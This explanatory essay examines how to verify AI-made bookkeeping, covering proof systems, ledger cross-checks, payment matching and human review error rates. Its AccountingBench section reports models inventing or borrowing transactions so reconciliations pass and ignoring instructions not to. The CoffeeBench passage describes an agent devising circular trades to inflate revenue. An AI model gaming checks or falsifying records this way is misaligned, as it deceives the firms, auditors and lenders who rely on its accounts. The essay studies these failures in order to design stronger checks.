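Checking a transcript of every step takes as much work as running the program, so the prover encodes the transcript as a much longer string in which a mistake anywhere affects many places. The verifier then needs to inspect only a few places at random. The prover must not be able to tailor its answers to the places inspected, so in some systems it commits to the whole string in advance, using a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change.

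The verifier saves work only on large enough computations. Walfish and Blumberg, who called the systems of the time "basically toys", compared some of them on multiplying two 128 by 128 matrices. Ordinary multiplication took 3.5 milliseconds, and every system took longer than that just to verify the result. The provers took several orders of magnitude longer than the ordinary multiplication.

Proofs have since become fast enough to apply to language models. According to *DiFR* (2025), one general-purpose system took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that handles about 110 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model on one high-end graphics processor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for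 MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the processor time of a normal run of the same model. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a similar overhead of 41 to 50 times for a rival system that works on smaller models. A proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so if each of the firm's 1,000 invoices needed one such request, the proofs would cost about $64 a month. But checking one proof takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core, while a graphics processor could repeat the original calculation in roughly two seconds. The proof is mainly useful to someone who has no graphics processor or can't get the model.

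Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a model's run takes much more computation than the run itself, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. It also uses exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, whereas AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic. Methods that need less computation give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with an earlier system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model. The new method records the run in under 6 milliseconds, but it relies on the assumption that a different computation would leave detectably different internal values.

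These systems also prove the output of a slightly different model from the one customers normally use, because they replace its rounded decimals with whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the most likely next token was the same in both versions only 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve, none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's most likely token at every position. A provider that wanted to prove its replies would therefore have to serve the whole-number version.

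The bigger problem for accounting is that a valid proof shows only that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. If the model misread the garage's 1,000 as 7,000, the proof would still be valid. Solberg points out that FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter reply, so a list of 1,000 entries could lose its last 300 unnoticed. His own system also proves that the reply ended where the model's rules require, but a model can leave out an invoice without stopping early.

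Such a proof would help an accounting firm that has tested one model thoroughly and wants to know that its software supplier hasn't substituted a cheaper one. Some proof systems can also hide the data. A company could, in principle, prove to a lender that its unpaid invoices add up to a certain amount without revealing its customers' names. The lender would still not know whether the invoices were genuine.

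### Is checking generally easier than doing?

P versus NP, a question in computer science, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this belief concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check in the first place. It therefore doesn't show that checking is easier than doing in general, although P versus NP is part of the reason many people expect it to be.

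His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do it, since a program that prints one word and ends is enough. But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the difficulty comes from borderline cases, and that the person checking can refuse them. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one barely taller than that, he doesn't need a precise instrument, because he can ask for a taller pile. If he can't tell whether a program stops, he can ask for one that obviously stops.

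This works well for a model's spreadsheets. If a reviewer can't follow a formula that calculates the whole tax bill in one cell, she can reject it and ask for one step per row. It works less well for the transactions themselves. If the garage replaced an engine with a more powerful one, the cost might be partly a repair and partly an improvement to the van. The reviewer can demand a clearer explanation, but the transaction itself will still be ambiguous.

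Other commenters on Wentworth's post note that how hard an answer is to check depends largely on what comes with it. One gives the example of numbers that are the product of two primes. They are easy to make, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to check it. If the maker also supplies the primes, the check is easy. Another commenter says the author of a program could supply a proof that it stops, and the checker could reject any proof that is too hard to follow. A bookkeeper can similarly refuse any entry without a reference to its source document.

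Wentworth's example also differs from most bookkeeping because any program that stops will do, so writing another one doesn't help to check the first. An invoice usually has one correct entry under the firm's policies. A competent checker can always make the entry again and compare, so checking should rarely take much longer than doing the work. Estimates are harder to check because two accountants can reach different but reasonable figures for customers' bad debts. The checker then has to judge the first accountant's reasons as well as make her own estimate.

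Wentworth also objects that a checker may face an adversary who looks for whatever the check will miss. In a ledger, that adversary is more likely to be a fraudster than the model, such as a supplier who sends a convincing invoice for work it never did. Wentworth adds that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano answers that delegation can work if there is a meaningful chance of catching problems, and that a problem is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

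Christiano is right that a reported mistake is easy to confirm in accounting. If someone says the firm has left out a garage bill and shows the bill, a bookkeeper can confirm the omission in a minute. But a firm that signs its accounts has to claim that nothing important is missing, and a list of confirmed and corrected mistakes doesn't establish that. One commenter makes the same objection to Christiano about software.

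In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most products in his house are worse than they could be in ways he never thought to check when he bought them. In the comments, he describes a desk and screen that put his neck at an awkward angle. He hadn't noticed the angle, and when his neck hurt later he had to work out why. He thinks people can delegate work on the qualities they know how to test, so the qualities they can't test become the main obstacle.

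A firm that chose its software by testing whether entries balance would not learn whether the software picks the right accounts. Wrong accounts were the more common mistake in the crypto-asset entries that Khattab and colleagues tested. A business owner may not know what else to check. In some countries, for example, a business that buys services from abroad must account for the VAT itself. If the model treats such an invoice as tax-free, the entry will still balance and match the payment, so an owner who doesn't know the rule will have no reason to look further.

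Several commenters object that Wentworth has changed Christiano's claim, which was that checking is easier than doing, not that checking is easy. One says that undetected flaws in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if making a better refrigerator would be easier than finding them. The owner's VAT problem fits that reply, since he couldn't have made the correct entry himself either. He may still be better off with the model than without it, but he needs someone who knows the rule to check its work.

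## What do bookkeeping cross-checks catch, and what do they miss?

A cross-check compares a figure with a second one that should match it, and many figures in bookkeeping can be checked this way. The gross total on an invoice must equal net plus VAT, and a payment appears both in the ledger and on the bank statement. The comparison usually takes only an addition or subtraction, so a program can do it for every item. How much it reveals depends largely on where the second figure came from.

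### Five common checks

Checking that net plus VAT equals the total can expose a misread amount only if the model copied all three figures from the bill instead of calculating some of them. So it is worth having the model copy even the figures a program could easily calculate.

Every entry should have equal debits and credits, and so should the whole ledger. Bookkeepers test this with a trial balance, which lists every account's balance, with debits in one column and credits in the other. According to AQA's *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, a syllabus from an English exam board, a trial balance can reveal wrong additions, entries with one side missing, swapped digits and different amounts on the two sides. Clerks often made such mistakes when they copied figures by hand from one book to another. Accounting software usually won't post an unbalanced entry, so the two columns nearly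 always match, even when the records contain other errors.

A control total is a sum that someone calculates before the work starts and compares with the same sum afterwards. If the month's 1,000 invoices come to 640,000 according to the suppliers' electronic files, the model's entries should also add 640,000 to what the firm owes. This catches some errors that counting documents does not. If the model skips the garage's invoice and posts another one twice, the count is still 1,000, but the total will be wrong unless the two amounts happen to be equal. If the model records the garage's 1,200 under another supplier, both the count and the total are still right. Some firms therefore also add up the supplier numbers, because that sum, though meaningless in itself, will change if one of the numbers does.

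Bank reconciliation has to allow for timing. In a worked example from AI Lab Library, the bank statement shows 36,799.25 at the end of December. The firm has recorded a deposit of 2,300 that reached the bank in January, and a cheque for 1,150 that nobody has cashed yet. The ledger should therefore show 36,799.25 + 2,300 − 1,150 = 37,949.25. In a software vendor's test covered in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, models that were good at arithmetic tended to score above 90% on bank reconciliation, while those that skipped the deposit adjustment did very badly.

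Comparing the ledger with the bank statement reveals missing, duplicated and wrongly recorded payments. It can't check invoices the firm hasn't paid yet. It also misses errors that led the firm to make a wrong payment. If the model misreads the garage's invoice for 1,200 as 8,400 and the firm pays 8,400, the ledger and the bank statement will both show 8,400.

A three-way match can prevent such a payment. Before paying, the firm compares the invoice with its order and its record of what arrived. If it ordered ten tyres at 80 each before tax and only eight came, a bill for ten fails the match because the firm owes 640, not 800. An order and a delivery without a bill may also mean that an invoice is missing. But rent, electricity and emergency repairs often have no order or delivery record to compare. Even when all three documents agree, the model can record the purchase in the wrong account.

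### Errors that leave the books in balance

AQA's syllabus lists six kinds of error that a trial balance does not reveal. Most of them can happen to the garage's invoice:

| Error | Example | What can find it | Does finding it require the invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody records the 1,200 | A count of documents, or the garage's statement of what it has billed | No |
| Wrong account of the same type | The 1,200 appears as a debt to another garage | The garage's statement, or the sum of supplier numbers | No, but a wrong expense account usually does |
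| Wrong account of a different type | The clutch, at 1,000, is under "vehicles" instead of "vehicle repairs" | Sometimes a list of each supplier's usual accounts | Usually, along with the firm's policy |
| Wrong original amount | The whole entry is for 8,400 instead of 1,200 | A three-way match, a control total or the garage's statement | Only if no other record shows the price |
| Reversed entry | The garage seems to owe the firm 1,200 | The garage's statement, or a rule that an invoice must increase the debt to the supplier | No |
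| Compensating errors | Rent of 210 debited as 120, and sales of 540 credited as 450 | A test of each entry on its own | No |

AAT Comment, from a British professional body for accountants, calls an entry in the wrong account of the right type an error of commission, and an entry in the wrong type of account an error of principle. According to the training site OpenTuition, an error of principle is worse because it changes profit, as when a clutch is recorded under "vehicles".

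A reversed entry makes a balance wrong by twice its amount. If a firm owes a garage 1,200 but the entry is reversed, the ledger shows the garage owing the firm 1,200, a difference of 2,400. So when a bookkeeper can't explain a difference of 2,400, she looks for a reversed entry of 1,200.

In OpenTuition's example of compensating errors, a rent debit and a sales credit are each 90 too low, so total debits still equal total credits. Bank reconciliation also passes because the bookkeeper recorded the cash correctly. But each entry is unbalanced, so accounting software would reject both. It would accept two balanced entries, one 90 too high and the other 90 too low, and a control total would also miss these errors because they cancel out.

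The revision site Save My Exams suggests using bank reconciliations and control accounts to find errors that the trial balance misses. A control account for suppliers holds the total owed to all of them, which should equal the sum of their individual balances. If a bookkeeper enters a garage's bill for 1,200 in the control account but forgets to enter it in the garage's own account, the two totals will differ. The comparison won't catch a bill entered under the wrong garage, because the totals still agree.

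An expense recorded in the wrong account is the hardest of these errors to find mechanically, because no outside record shows how the firm classifies an expense such as a clutch. But the firm can redo a sample of entries to estimate how common the problem is.

### How much does a balanced entry prove?

In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025) tested how often models write entries that balance but are wrong. They used Beancount, a program that keeps a ledger as plain text and reports an error if an entry doesn't balance or names an unknown account. They asked five small models to invent transactions that would change a company's ability to pay its short-term debts, and to write the entries for them.

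The researchers checked a sample of 300 results, 60 from each model. Two of the models wrote no entries. Beancount rejected 123 of the other three models' 180 entries and accepted 57. Only 25 of the accepted entries were right.

One of the wrong entries recorded a company receiving 700 in cash from the "sale" of its own long-term debts. The entry balanced because it increased both cash and debts by 700. It would have been correct for a new loan, but a company can't raise money by selling its own debts.

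Beancount rejected 79% of the 155 wrong entries. More than half of the entries it accepted were still wrong because the models got so few right. If a model were right 90% of the time and Beancount caught the same share of errors, only about 2% of accepted entries would be wrong.

Beancount's detection rate would probably change with better models. Figueroa and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and 2024, and many of those models' errors were unbalanced entries or invented account names, which a program can easily reject. Better models make fewer of these errors. If most of their remaining errors are wrong choices among real accounts, as in the crypto-asset entries that Khattab and colleagues tested, Beancount will catch a much smaller share of the errors.

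### Which invoices did the customer pay?

Customers often settle several invoices with one transfer, and the bookkeeper must work out which ones. Suppose a customer has unpaid invoices for 300, 500, 700 and 1,000, and pays 1,500. The payment could cover the invoices for 500 and 1,000, or the ones for 300, 500 and 700. The customer's remaining debt is the same either way, so the trial balance and the bank reconciliation both pass. But if the bookkeeper chooses wrongly, the firm will send reminders for invoices the customer has already paid.

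A payment could cover any combination of 30 open invoices, so there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sets. A person who tried one set per second would need 34 years to try them all. If a model proposes a set, a person can check that it matches the payment by adding up the invoices.

*The Subset Sum Matching Problem* (Wu, Torres and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general version, in which groups of records on one side can match groups on the other. Finding even one match is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case, although a proposed match is quick to check.

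Thirty invoices are not many for a computer, though. One of Wu and colleagues' programs splits the longer list in two and stores one half's possible totals so it can quickly compare them with the other half's. Each half of a list of 30 has only 32,768 possible totals, so the search should take only a moment. Adding two invoices roughly doubles the work.

A bigger difficulty is that the computer may find too many answers. If no invoice is above 10,000.00, the 30 together total at most 300,000.00, which allows at most about 30 million different totals in cents. With 1.07 billion possible sets of invoices, an average of about 36 sets share each total. A set that adds up exactly may therefore be one of dozens that do, and the match is no reason to prefer it to the others.

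Most sets contain around half the invoices, so their totals cluster around half the debt. If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000.00, a payment of about half the debt will match roughly 270 sets. Wu and colleagues also allow small differences between the two sides, as bookkeepers sometimes do. Accepting a difference of up to 1.00 in either direction raises the average number of matching sets from 36 to about 7,200.

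A match is much better evidence if it involves only a few invoices. Thirty invoices can form only 4,525 sets of three or fewer. If the amounts are evenly spread, the chance that any wrong set of that size matches a given payment to the cent is well under 1%. But real amounts are often round or identical. If ten of the invoices are for the same monthly fee of 250, 45 different pairs match a payment of 500.

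So the bookkeeper needs more than the amounts. Many customers send a list of the invoices they are paying or put the invoice numbers in the payment reference. Wu and colleagues deliberately use only amounts, but note that a firm can combine their method with one that matches descriptions. *Solving Subset Sum Problems using Quantum Inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2022) describes a program that finds possible sums in a financial table and leaves a similar decision to an auditor, who judges whether the relationships make sense.

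### Models that force the books to agree

The best-known test of AI on a whole year of bookkeeping is AccountingBench, which Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published in July 2025. Models had to close the books each month for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

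The models had not simply lost track of a long conversation, because the Penrose team started each month with a fresh context (the text a model has in front of it) and kept past decisions available to look up. The team also gave the models the company's chart of accounts, eight months of earlier transactions, and tools for searching the data and running programs. Team members described this setup in an online discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces.

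Some models still passed the reconciliation checks even though their books were wrong. Penrose said they could do this by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". In a log that one commenter quoted, a model struggling with plus and minus signs wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." A team member said the errors looked more like reward hacking (satisfying a test without doing what it is meant to measure) than pure hallucination. Explicitly telling the models not to do this helped at first, but they eventually ignored the instructions.

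Suppose the model records a 1,200 payment to the garage twice, so the ledger shows 1,200 less cash than the bank. Adding an invented customer payment of 1,200 makes the balances agree, but the duplicate is still there and sales are now too high. The next month then starts from books that look correct. Errors also accumulated when the models didn't cover them up with false entries. The team described an opening bank balance that differed from the statement by more than 100,000 dollars, and the models could not explain the difference. They tended to do nothing, or to make a first pass without removing duplicates.

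People also add entries only to make the figures match. Accountants call such an entry a plug, and one commenter in the discussion said bookkeepers make them all the time.

AccountingBench covers one company and models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to current models' accuracy. Penrose's chart shows only the best of three runs for each model, so typical results may have been worse. Penrose does not seem to have repeated the test with newer models. The closest recent measure is APEX-Accounting, on which no tested model was reliable. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), who helped create it, point out that a model can work out the right intermediate answer, drop it, and then write a bad journal entry.

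Newer models can do well on small jobs, but their users may not check much of the work. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to prepare a year's accounts for a small software business. The job took about six minutes. Moriarity then confirmed that his bank and payment-processor balances, 2,638.11 and 90.59, added up to the 2,728.70 of cash in the report.

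Claude had built the books from those same two accounts. As AI Lab Library notes, books that come straight from bank statements agree with the bank automatically. The match is still evidence that Claude had not dropped or duplicated a transaction, but not that the categories are right. The two partners had taken out 14,000 during the year, which Moriarity told Claude to treat as distributions of profit. Recording it as an expense instead would have reduced profit from about 14,900 to 900 without changing the cash balance.

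We also can't tell from the cash balance whether unpaid bills are missing, because it would match the bank balance with or without them. Moriarity had asked for accounts that include income and costs before the money moves. But the partners' stakes add up to exactly the cash balance, so the accounts seem to contain no unpaid bills or other assets at the end of the year, which may be right for such a small business.

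### Why a check used as a target is weaker evidence

Agreement with the bank is normally good evidence that the books are right, because wrong books rarely agree by accident. Suppose a model reconciles 1,000 accounts and gets 700 right, and that one in 100 wrong reconciliations agrees by chance. Then 700 right ones and 3 wrong ones pass, so a reconciliation that passes is almost certainly right. But if the model adjusts every wrong one until it agrees, all 1,000 pass, and the chance that any one of them is right is 70%, the same as before the check.

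A wrong answer can pass a check even if the model never invents anything. If each wrong attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 wrong attempts will pass. Payment matching is especially vulnerable. If hundreds of sets of invoices add up to the same payment, a model asked to find the right set can easily return a wrong one that passes the check.

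Telling a model that its balance is wrong may help it find the real mistake, but the effects can be mixed. When *FinBalance* gave models the differences between their reported balances and those their own entries implied, more balance sheets came out right, but smaller models became worse at identifying contradictions between documents.

A commenter discussing AccountingBench argued that if a program can easily test the requirements, it doesn't matter how many bad attempts a model makes before it passes. Another argued for better checks, since human accountants use the same tricks. Both are right about errors the checks cover, and a firm can make these errors much harder to hide by using several checks against records the model can't change.

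For example, the firm could let the model read the bank statement but not edit it. A program could then require every cash entry to cite a line of the statement, and never accept the same line twice. An invented customer payment of 1,200 would fail because it has no bank line. If the model cited the line of an old, unrelated transaction instead, the entry would fail because an earlier entry had already used that line. If the program also required a numbered source document for each entry, the model would need a real document as well as a real payment.

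The model also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't explain a difference. Bookkeepers have long recorded such differences in a suspense account, where an unexplained 1,200, for example, stays visible until someone finds the cause. If a firm accepts only a difference of zero, it gives the model a reason to hide the problem.

The number of checks matters less than where their figures come from. A statement from the garage is better evidence than several tests on figures the model calculated, because neither the model nor the firm produced it. As a firm blocks the easier ways for wrong entries to pass its checks, a larger share of the remaining errors will be kinds the checks don't cover, such as costs recorded in the wrong expense account.

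Outside records are also less useful if the other business takes part in the deception. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, six AI agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or profit. In a simple circular trade, one company sells coffee to another for 10,000 and buys it back for the same price, so both report 10,000 more in sales. If both companies keep proper records, every order, delivery, invoice and payment can match.

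These trades needed the rival's agreement, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. If a rival had agreed, the firm's accountant could have reconciled every payment but would still have needed to ask why the company was buying back its own coffee.

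## How many errors do people find when they review work without redoing it?

An entry can pass every cross-check and still have a misread price or the wrong account, so many firms ask a person to review it. Comparing an entry with its invoice takes less time than making the entry again, but it finds fewer mistakes. The clearest measurements of the difference come from copying tasks, in which every figure has one right answer.

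### Comparing by eye, or typing it again

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to copy 30 paper data sheets into a computer in one of three ways. One group typed every sheet once. Another did the same and then compared the screen with the paper by eye. The last group typed everything twice, so that the computer could flag any difference between the two. The students who compared by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who compared by eye got a wrong value for a standard statistic.

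Preliminary results from 2009 show how long each method took:

| Method | Average minutes | Average errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Typing once | 30.6 | 11.59 |
| Typing once, then comparing by eye | 37.2 | 10.21 |
| Typing twice | 48.1 | 0.38 |

Comparing by eye took nearly 7 extra minutes and removed one or two errors at most. Typing twice took about 17 extra minutes and removed 11. Redoing the work was slower, but it took only about a third as much time per error removed.

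These students were checking their own typing, and people may be worse at seeing their own mistakes than someone else's. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, tested this on 560 forms from Japan's kidney transplant registry. Operators had made 358 typing errors in 104,720 fields. To check them, operators either typed the data again or used a method in which one person reads the typed data aloud while another follows on the original form. The share of errors found was:

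| Method | Same operator as before | Different operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Typing again | 69.0% | 88.3% |

A different operator found about 20 percentage points more of the errors with either method. Typing again took 74.8 hours in total, and reading aloud took 57.9. Comparing a model's figures with the invoices is roughly what the different operator did when reading aloud, so 60% is a reasonable first guess at the share of misread amounts a reviewer would catch.

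Redoing work can also leave errors, because somebody must settle the disagreements between the two versions. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) asked 412 students to find errors planted in 20 data sheets. Double entry was again the most accurate method. But when students using it left an error, it was always because they had made the two versions match each other instead of the paper original, sometimes by adding a new mistake. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

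A firm that redoes a model's entries would have many disagreements to resolve. If the model gets 5% of 1,000 invoices wrong and the bookkeeper gets 3% wrong, they will disagree on nearly 80, and the model will be right on nearly 30 of those.

Reperformance also has to go back to the original records. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008. Typing data from a form once gave an error rate of 0.29%, and typing it twice gave 0.14%. But when people read through patients' medical records and picked out the values a study needed, the error rate was 6.57%. The studies counted errors in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold. Typing a form twice doesn't catch a value that was already wrong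 on the form, because both entries will match. Most bookkeeping is closer to picking values out of medical records, since someone has to find the right amount on the invoice and decide what the purchase was.

### What spreadsheet reviewers miss

Checking a spreadsheet takes more thought than checking copied data, because the reviewer has to decide whether each formula makes sense. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

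If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three students would all miss it only about 5% of the time (0.37³), and the groups would have found 95% of the errors. They found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone. Suppose a single student finds half of the errors 95% of the time and the other half 31% of the time. The average is still 63%, but three students together will find only about 84%, close to the actual result. Adding reviewers therefore helps much less than the calculation assuming independence suggests, and more reviewers of the same kind will probably miss the remaining errors too.

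In discussion, the groups only pooled the errors that members had already found, and one group dropped one of them. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of students who had worked alone into every possible group of three, and the combined results included an average of 81% of the errors. A firm can therefore merge its reviewers' lists without holding a meeting.

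The 63% wasn't the result of rushing. Panko took steps to prevent hasty work, and according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the students took about 45 minutes to inspect only some 20 different formulas. They did worse on longer formulas. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 people. Panko contrasts this with the 95% to 99% accuracy per formula or calculation that people usually achieve when they do the work themselves.

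Planted errors may not resemble real ones, so *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used 97 mistakes that students had made by accident while forecasting a company's income. Other students found 56% of them. They found 69% of the slips, where a student had the right idea but entered it wrongly, and only 48% of the mistakes in the idea itself. The gap is uncertain because there were only 16 slips, but it is plausible, since a slip often leaves something odd on the screen while a wrong idea can produce a tidy formula.

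A clutch recorded under "vehicles" is a mistake of this kind. Omissions can be even harder to spot because there is nothing on the screen to see. According to Panko's review, people rarely detect them, especially when the author has misunderstood the situation. But Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 58% of people noticed that a formula left out a variable, while only 32% noticed a mistyped number in the data. A reviewer who knows what a formula should contain can see that a variable is missing, but can't tell that a price is wrong just by looking at it.

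*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which qualified accountants found only slightly more errors than business students, and experienced spreadsheet users found no more than beginners, though they worked faster. However, anyone with some business training could recognise these errors. Experience may matter more for tax or unusual transactions, because the reviewer has to know the rule.

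### Why good software makes errors harder to notice

The people in these experiments knew they were looking for mistakes, but someone who reviews a usually reliable model's work every day has less reason to expect one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking properly for evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, people who had it missed the problem more often than people who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when their instruments showed it was wrong. A bookkeeper can likewise accept a model's suggestion of "vehicles" even with the invoice for the clutch open on her screen.

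People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even without a computer's advice. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the same happens in bookkeeping, a more accurate model will make errors rarer, reviewers will miss a larger share of them, and part of the improvement will be lost.

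One reason people miss rare errors is that checking for them stops being worth the effort. In the earlier example, a ten-minute check finds 90% of errors. Each error it finds saves 540 minutes, because the bookkeeper spends one hour redoing the work instead of losing ten hours to the error later. The check therefore saves more time than it takes only if the error rate is above 10/(0.9 × 540), or about 2%.

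*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this sort of reasoning on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures in AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. The experimenters set the error rate and told the model what it was. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile under the costs in the prompt. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. At low error rates it missed errors because it looked less, with no sign that it also became worse at noticing them.

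This is not direct evidence about people, whose attention also drifts. But if human reviewers behave even roughly like this, a small improvement in a model could lead a firm to replace careful checking with almost none. That may be sensible if the error rate really is below 2%. However, the firm knows the rate only from past checks, and after it stops checking, it will not find out if a software update or a new supplier's invoices push the rate back up.

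### Do accountants trust AI too much?

Experiments that ask accountants to spot errors in generative AI output are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which finance managers decided how far to accept an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. These managers trusted the AI evidence more, but they weren't looking for a mistake, and their trust may have been reasonable.

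Moone (2026), in *Study*, writes that some experienced auditors who don't know AI well may instead be less inclined to accept information from it. Distrust doesn't always lead to better checking. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes research in which auditors were less likely to follow up warnings from data tests they had not helped to design. A firm that sends only exceptions to a person, as Mysko recommends, depends on that person taking the exceptions seriously.

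In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in an AI-generated research paper. The experimenters had inserted 36 errors and gave everyone the same paper and code, but only some people had an AI tool for auditing the paper. A direct test for accountants could copy this design, using a month of AI-made entries to compare people who only review them with people who also redo them. At least one condition would need very few errors, since a good model will make few.

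Giving the reviewer an AI assistant may not solve the problem. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), teams checked whether they could reproduce published social science research. People with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people alone.

### Turning a search into a lookup

A firm can make review faster without making it less thorough by linking each figure to its line in the source document, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. Suppose a model takes 40 figures from a set of leases and loan agreements. If finding each figure takes three minutes and comparing it takes ten seconds, the review takes more than two hours without links and about seven minutes with them.

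A link is useful because it lets the reviewer check the figure herself. In 2023 the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an AI's explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. They were trying to explain why, in many experiments, people given an AI's advice and an explanation rarely did better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

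For example, a model could record a clutch under "vehicles" and generate the explanation that the cost relates to the delivery van, which is an asset. Both statements are true, but they make the wrong entry more convincing. Links to the words "replace clutch" and to the firm's policy on repairs would let the reviewer see the mistake in seconds.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford tested how the effort of checking affects over-reliance, meaning agreement with an AI when it is wrong. In five studies with a total of 731 people, participants used a simulated AI's advice to find the exit from a maze. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference to over-reliance. When it was hard, an easy-to-follow explanation reduced over-reliance, because tracing a highlighted path takes much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more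 money. So people checked more when checking took less effort or when they had more to gain, rather than simply trusting the computer blindly.

Mazes suit this kind of checking because a path either reaches the exit or doesn't. In accounting, a link to a figure's source can lead to a matching number in the wrong place, such as last year's column or a table in thousands, so the reviewer has to read the headings too. For an estimate of bad debts, a link can show the unpaid invoices but not how many customers will pay.

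Links also don't show what the model left out. A contract summary can list the rent and the deposit, with correct links for both, but omit a penalty for leaving early. Working links may make the reviewer less likely to read the contract itself.

To find omissions, she has to start from what should be there. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool for checking the management report that German companies publish with their accounts. The tool finds relevant passages and links them to the disclosures that the law requires. An auditor can follow the links in both directions, so an auditor who starts from the legal requirements can notice one that has no passage. This works because the law lists the required disclosures, whereas nobody has a list of every unusual clause that a contract might contain.

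### Cheap checks that nobody makes

In 2025 the Australian arm of the accounting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained AI-generated errors, including references to academic works that don't exist. An academic noticed these references after publication. The refund was nearly 98,000 Australian dollars, about 20% of the contract, according to Lugo in *AI's hidden price tag*. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, counted 19 suspected fabrications in the 234-page report.

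Checking whether a cited paper exists takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the subject. Checking 150 references would take perhaps five hours. This would have exposed the invented papers, though confirming that the real ones support the claims takes much longer. Deloitte had the staff and money to check that the papers existed, so the difficulty and price of doing so can't explain the failure.

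Skipped checks seem to be common. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* reports that 35% of workers rarely or only occasionally check AI output before using it. The survey comes from a careers website and covers workers in general, so it is weak evidence about accountants. But reviewers often have good reasons of their own to skip a check. In the earlier example, the firm loses ten hours when an error is missed. If the reviewer expects a missed error to lead only to an awkward half-hour conversation months later, while finding it today would mean an hour of rework, she is personally better off not finding it.

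Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026), an opinion piece, makes the same argument about pay. A reviewer whose employer mainly rewards speed will tend to approve whatever she is given, and one who faces no consequences for errors will focus on something else. It recommends holding reviewers accountable for mistakes found after the review. This is reasonable when mistakes are found quickly, but a tax error may not be found until the reviewer has left.

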